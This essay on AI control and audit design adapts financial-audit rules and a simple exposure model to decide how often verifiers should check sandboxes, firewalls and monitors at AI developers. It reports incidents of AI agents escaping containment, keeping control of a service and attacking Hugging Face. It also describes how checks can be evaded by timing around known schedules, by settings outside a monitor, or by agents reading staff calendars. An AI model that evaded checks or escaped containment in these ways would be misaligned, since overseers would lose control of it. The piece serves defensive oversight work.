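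Multiplying the risks can also mislead. PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, warns that the model leaves out some factors, and its worked table treats the risks as independent. But an administrator who can get past the developer's controls may also prepare the documents that the verifier reads. If the verifier's tests miss half of the errors that get past the controls, instead of 12.5%, the audit risk in the example rises from 5% to 20%.

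### When auditors have to test again

Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), publishes its own edition of the international auditing rules. Its *ISA (UK) 330 (Revised July 2017)* (2017) lets auditors reuse an earlier year's test of a control if they confirm, by observation or inspection as well as by asking, that the control hasn't changed significantly. They must test again in the current year if a change makes the old result less relevant, or if they rely on the control to guard against a significant risk (one that needs special attention). Otherwise they must retest at least every third audit, and test some controls every year to spread the work out. The Australian standard setter, AUASB, uses almost the same words. PCAOB is stricter and expects some new evidence every year about every control an auditor relies on.

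A sandbox around an agent that could break into other companies would surely count as guarding against a significant risk, so even the British rules would require testing it every year. But a yearly interval is natural only for accounts, because companies publish them annually.

Auditors must check the figures for every important type of transaction, however good the controls are. FRC's reasons are that auditors may misjudge where the risks lie and that managers can override controls. Both reasons apply to AI developers. A verifier may not think to ask about a test environment run by a supplier, and a senior engineer may be able to order an exception to the network policy.

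Auditors also can't treat correct figures as proof that the controls work, because there may have been no errors for the controls to catch. PCAOB's *AS 2201* lets them consider a clean record when deciding how much to test, but still requires them to test the controls directly. The same reasoning applies to a monitor that has raised no alarms.

If a company's records exist only in its computer systems, auditors may have to test the controls over those systems as well as the figures, because otherwise they can't rely on the records. Similarly, a connection test shows only whether a firewall is working at the time of the test. To find out whether it was working earlier, a verifier has to rely on logs, and so needs evidence about who could have changed them.

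### How long could a failure stay hidden?

The auditing rules limit how long an auditor can go without retesting a control, but they give no way to calculate a suitable interval. A simple model can show how tamper signals affect the interval between direct checks. The numbers here are illustrative, not measurements.

Suppose a measure fails at random λ times a day on average, somebody checks it directly every *T* days, and every check finds and repairs any failure. Signals catch a share *s* of failures at once. The remaining failures, at a rate of (1 − *s*)λ a day, stay silent until the next check. Since they can begin at any point between two checks, they last *T*/2 days on average. The share of time for which the measure is silently broken is therefore about

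(1 − *s*) × λ × *T*/2

This is a good approximation as long as silent failures are much less frequent than checks. If the firewall fails once every 200 days and there are no signals, checking it every 10 days leaves it silently broken 2.5% of the time. With signals that catch 80% of failures, checking every 50 days gives the same 2.5%, so the signals can replace four out of five direct checks.

That saving shrinks quickly when the same fault can break both the firewall and the signal. If 30% of firewall failures also disable the signal, and the signal catches 80% of the rest, *s* falls to 0.56. With checks every 50 days, the firewall would then be silently broken 5.5% of the time. Somebody would have to check it about every 23 days to get back to 2.5%.

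The model assumes that staff act on a signal immediately. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents kept control of the company's package service for about eight days after the first alert. An eight-day delay after every signal would add another 3.2% (0.8 × 8/200), which is more than the 2.5% from silent failures. Responding faster could therefore help more than checking more often.

The 2.5% figure also assumes that checks always find the fault. If each check has only a 50% chance of finding it, a silent failure lasts three times as long on average, and 2.5% becomes 7.5%. Repeating a check doesn't help with faults it can't detect, such as an unknown flaw in a supporting program.

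Two schedules with the same exposure can carry very different risks. The next table compares two such schedules over 1,000 days, assuming that harm starts to develop as soon as the firewall fails and that a signal or a check stops it.

| | Checks every 10 days, no signals | Checks every 50 days, signals catch 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time silently broken | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Number of silent failures | 5 | 1 |
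| Average length of a silent failure | 5 days | 25 days |
| Failures that last long enough for harm that takes 2 days | 4 | About 1 |
| Failures that last long enough for harm that takes 20 days | 0 | 0.6 |

Tamper signals are much better than direct checks against quick harm, because most of the damage would be done before the next check, even with checks every ten days. Frequent checks are better when harm is slow, because they always happen in time. A developer that replaces checks with signals therefore accepts fewer but longer failures, which is a poor choice if the danger is an agent that quietly weakens safety research over several weeks.

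### Opponents who know the schedule

An administrator who wants to run a secret job online will time lifting the block around the checks. If checks take place on a known date every 50 days, the administrator can lift the block the day after one check and restore it the day before the next. The firewall would then be open 96% of the time and pass every check. The model's λ describes accidents, so it isn't useful in this case.

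The value of *s* can be just as misleading. Signals that catch 80% of accidental failures may catch almost none of an insider's changes, because the insider can look for ways to change the firewall that don't trigger them. The FRC recognises a similar problem in accounting. Auditors who have identified a risk of deliberate manipulation may conclude that they can't extend a mid-year result to the end of the year.

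Unannounced checks keep an insider from knowing when it is safe to lift the block. Suppose a verifier decides at random each day whether to check, with a 2% chance of doing so. Checks then happen every 50 days on average, but the insider can't use past checks to predict the next one. An insider who lifts the block for 30 days has about a 45% chance of being caught, compared with about 4% for two days. Random timing therefore helps catch long violations, but infrequent checks will still miss most short ones. An even chance of catching the two-day violation would require a check about every three or four days on average.

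Random timing also leaves faults undetected for longer. With regular checks, a fault that appears at a random moment goes undetected for 25 days on average. With random checks at the same average rate, it goes undetected for about 50 days, because the expected time until the next check is the same no matter when the last one happened. The firewall with good signals would then have an undetected fault about 5% of the time instead of 2.5%. A verifier who worries about both accidents and insiders should keep a regular schedule and add some random checks.

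Checking on one random day in each 50-day period gives an insider useful information. If the check happens on day five, the insider knows that there won't be another for the next 45 days.

Verifiers can also be unpredictable about what they test. PCAOB requires auditors to make some of their work unpredictable, and suggests testing accounts that would normally be too small to examine, changing the timing, arriving unannounced and visiting different sites from year to year. An AI verifier could likewise test environments that the developer considers low-risk, which could also help catch honest mistakes. For example, Anthropic had paid less attention to tests run by third parties in its hardening work, and its models got online during those tests.

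Charnock and colleagues list unannounced assessments, timed by the evaluator, as one option for AI developers. At the other extreme, the developer schedules each assessment. An evaluator who already works in the building can start a test at any time, but a visitor who needs a security pass, a locked room and an escort can hardly arrive unannounced. The evaluator should keep the schedule off any system that the developer's AI agents can read, since an agent with access to staff calendars or messages might learn when to expect a test.

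### Six conditions for checking less often

The closest precedent for relying on old tests is what the PCAOB calls "benchmarking". It applies only to fully automated controls, because they don't fail through human fatigue or carelessness. The auditor tests the control once to establish a baseline. In later years, the auditor may skip that test after confirming that the control hasn't changed, as long as the company has effective controls over program changes, access and computer operations, and someone keeps testing those controls. The auditor eventually has to establish a new baseline, but there is no fixed deadline.

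This is very close to the argument for vouching in June for a firewall that passed its check in March. But accountants didn't design benchmarking for operators who might falsify their own records, or for failures that can cause damage within days, so a verifier of AI measures would need further conditions. The list below is a synthesis, and neither the auditing standards nor the rules for nuclear inspection contain all six conditions.

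| Condition for checking a measure less often | Basis |
|---|---|
| Somebody has tested the measure directly, and it passed | Auditing rules on benchmarking |
| The developer controls every route by which the measure could change | Auditing rules on program changes and access; the extension to AI agents is a synthesis |
| The signals don't share causes of failure with the measure, and somebody tests them | Nuclear inspectors' use of independent devices; the need to test AI signals is a synthesis |
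| The operator can't rewrite the evidence | Designs for logs with outside witnesses; auditors value independent evidence but don't insist on it throughout |
| Harm takes longer than detection | Timing of nuclear inspections; the application to AI is a synthesis |
| Full checks resume automatically after a change, an alarm or a gap in the evidence | Auditing rules on changes and nuclear rules on broken seals; the automatic trigger is a synthesis |

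The requirement for a baseline is the easiest to defend. Without it, Anthropic's test machines would have met every condition about changes, even though they were online from the start.

A baseline can also become outdated while the measure stays the same. PCAOB gives the example of a program that assumes a file contains only positive amounts and stops being effective when negative amounts appear. Putting a more capable model into an old sandbox could have the same effect. In late 2025, Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days. At that pace, a sandbox tested once a year would have to contain about three new models that the test didn't cover. Each new model should therefore get its own escape test before anyone relies on the old result.

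Controlling every route of change is much harder. Even in accounting, a program that calculates interest may depend on a separate table of rates, so checking that nobody has edited the program isn't enough. Similarly, METR found that a setting outside Anthropic's monitor could greatly reduce monitoring. No reviewer can be certain they have found every such route. A developer can make changes easier to control by moving the firewall onto a small separate system that few people and no agents can change. For much the same reason, the PCAOB considers benchmarking especially effective for purchased software that the customer can't modify.

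The measure also has to be fairly stable. In the earlier example, checking every 50 days instead of every ten saves four checks out of five. But if the verifier has to test again after each relevant change, four such changes in 50 days bring the total back to five. To decide which changes are relevant, FRC suggests distinguishing a system update that lets a company print a new report, which probably doesn't affect an old test result, from one that changes how the system calculates the figures, which does. For a sandbox, a new layout for the log would be harmless, but a new entry on the list of permitted connections would require a test. If a company changes its network rules every day, the only realistic way to meet this condition is to have a program run the test after every change.

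The contractor-feedback gap at Anthropic shows why signals must be independent of the measures they monitor. One setting disabled both the classifiers and their log, so the signal's catch rate for that fault was zero, regardless of how well it caught other faults. A verifier should estimate *s* by causing several kinds of harmless faults, including some in the systems that the measure and its signal share. Using only faults the signal has already caught would overstate *s*.

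How much a verifier needs evidence that the operator can't rewrite depends on whom the verifier suspects. An internal auditor looking for careless mistakes can mostly use the company's own logs. If an outsider suspects the company itself, they need fingerprints of those logs held elsewhere, or a second record from a party with no stake in the result.

Verifiers also need a rule for missing evidence. Under the PCAOB's sampling standard, an item the auditor can't examine ordinarily counts as a failure of the control. This is strict but sensible, because otherwise a company could improve its results by losing its worst records. Suppose a verifier samples 60 agent runs to support a claim that monitoring fails in fewer than 5% of them, and six transcripts are missing. Those six count as failures, and two would normally be enough to reject the claim. In the Hugging Face incident, about 10% of the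 agents' activity on the message board was missing from the transcripts, so a claim about those agents would probably have failed this test because of the missing records alone.

Of the conditions for less direct checking, containment measures are most likely to fail the one about the speed of harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so over three days, and a thief might copy a model's weights in less time. Checking a sandbox every ten days would be too slow for either. Anthropic's rule that somebody must check the network configuration before every cybersecurity evaluation is better suited to quick harm than simply shortening the interval, because the person checking can find an open connection before an agent can use it.

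Some direct checks can still be run less often, because they take much more effort than others. A script can attempt a forbidden connection before every run with almost no effort, so there is little reason to drop that test. An escape test by a capable model may take days, and a drill that measures the human response interrupts people's work. Good tamper signals and tight permissions can justify running fewer escape tests and drills on a system that hasn't changed.

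Full checks should resume automatically after an alert because people under pressure tend to explain alarms away, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June 2026. Under a better rule, the staff would have treated the sandbox as untested from the moment of the alert, whatever they thought had caused it. Nuclear inspectors treat a broken seal in a similar way.

An automatic rule only works with signals that rarely give false alarms. A signal that gives a false alarm every ten days triggers as many full checks as a ten-day schedule would. That will tempt the developer to make the signal less sensitive, which lowers *s*. Anyone proposing fewer checks should therefore publish both the signal's catch rate and its false alarm rate.

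Sometimes a condition for less direct checking isn't met and the developer won't allow a full check. Financial auditors who can't get the evidence they need must say so, by qualifying their opinion or declining to give one. The PCAOB tells auditors who decline to give an opinion on a company's controls not to list the tests they did, because readers might find the list too reassuring. AI evaluators have more reason to describe their work, since outsiders know little about these systems. But they should be just as clear that an old test result no longer supports the claim.

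Most outsiders lack the baseline test result that the list requires. The published terms of OpenAI's agreements with evaluators include no sandbox test, so outsiders have no independent result to keep up to date by checking permissions and tamper signals.

### Should assessment be continuous?

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators should work continuously inside AI developers. A monitoring system changes along with the agents it watches, so findings about it can quickly go out of date. Evaluators who stay can follow those changes, look into new concerns and test whether a repair still works months later. They would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, and serious incidents or major changes would prompt separate investigations.

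Where this isn't yet possible, Charnock and colleagues would accept periodic reviews of flexible length, with follow-ups after important events, but only as a temporary measure. The early assessments give their view some support. METR spent three weeks on Anthropic's monitoring and covered only some of the questions that Charnock and colleagues think an assessment should ask. The investigation at OpenAI was supposed to take two days on site and took six. Under a contract for a fixed two-day visit, the investigators would have left before receiving the fuller set of transcripts.

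Continuous assessment would also speed up the response to an incident, because the contracts, accounts and computers would already be in place and the evaluators would know the systems. After the Hugging Face incident, outside investigators first had to learn how OpenAI had put together the data it gave them.

The first argument against continuous assessment is that it takes up engineers, security staff, lawyers and managers all year. Charnock and colleagues expect the burden on evaluators to be relatively heavier, because few organisations are qualified to do this work. Evaluators may have to move staff from research or from testing models before release. If those staff spend all year inside two or three large developers, smaller developers may get no outside checks.

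Secrecy is a stronger objection to continuous work than to short visits. Evaluators who sit near engineers for months will overhear conversations and learn how the company approaches problems, even if they never open a confidential file. Screening their notes can't remove that knowledge. Employees may also tell them about worries they haven't raised with management. A developer may dislike this, but it is one of the main benefits of a long stay for a verifier.

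Inspection can weaken containment. An account that can test every part of a firewall may also be able to open it, which makes the account worth stealing. A thief has about 17 times as long to steal an evaluator's account if access lasts all year rather than three weeks. Gomez and colleagues describe the same trade-off inside a company, where access to technical systems gives auditors better evidence but creates a security risk.

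An evaluator can be present continuously without always having powerful access, so this objection is weaker than it first appears. The developer could grant the necessary permissions for each test and let them expire afterwards, as Anthropic has done for employees who need model weights. It would have to do this without warning the people being tested, perhaps by using a program that approves requests within limits agreed in advance. Every access control review should also cover the evaluator's accounts.

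The exposure model can show how much these costs should affect the interval between checks. Let *K* be the cost of one direct check, including disruption and the risk of leaks, and *h* the cost of each day on which a measure is silently broken. The average daily cost is then

*K*/*T* + (1 − *s*) × λ × *h* × *T*/2

Checking more often increases the first term and reduces the second. The total is lowest when

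*T* = √(2*K* / ((1 − *s*) × λ × *h*))

If the best interval between direct checks is ten days without tamper signals, signals that catch 80% of failures lengthen it to about 22 days. The measure is then silently broken only 1.1% of the time. Extending the interval to 50 days would use the whole benefit of the signals to reduce checking, leaving the measure no safer than it was without them.

Because the best interval grows with the square root of the cost of a check, the dispute about cost also matters less than it sounds. If critics are right that each check costs four times as much as supporters think, the best interval only doubles. If failures are four times as common because the developer's systems change quickly, the interval should halve. The formula doesn't determine *h*, and people who expect a containment failure to be a catastrophe will put it far higher than those who expect an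 embarrassing repair. The formula also covers only accidental failures, and the risk that an insider learns the schedule is a separate reason to keep some checks random.

Embedding evaluators lowers *K* in one respect, because the vetting and legal work happen once instead of before every visit. Another seeded test may then take only a few hours. This is probably the best practical argument for continuous assessment, although the developer has to accept a greater risk to its secrets.

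An evaluator who works inside a company all year doesn't need to check everything continuously. Gomez and colleagues recommend auditing different subjects at different frequencies. They expect audits of models to go out of date soonest, audits of access controls to last longer, and audits of decision-making and oversight to last longest. Checks on models also disrupt a developer most, because they can hold up a release. A resident evaluator could follow the same order, testing each new model before staff start using it and reviewing the board's oversight once a year. Visitors who come on dates agreed with the developer could also do much of this work, but they would be poorly placed to catch anyone who planned around their visits.
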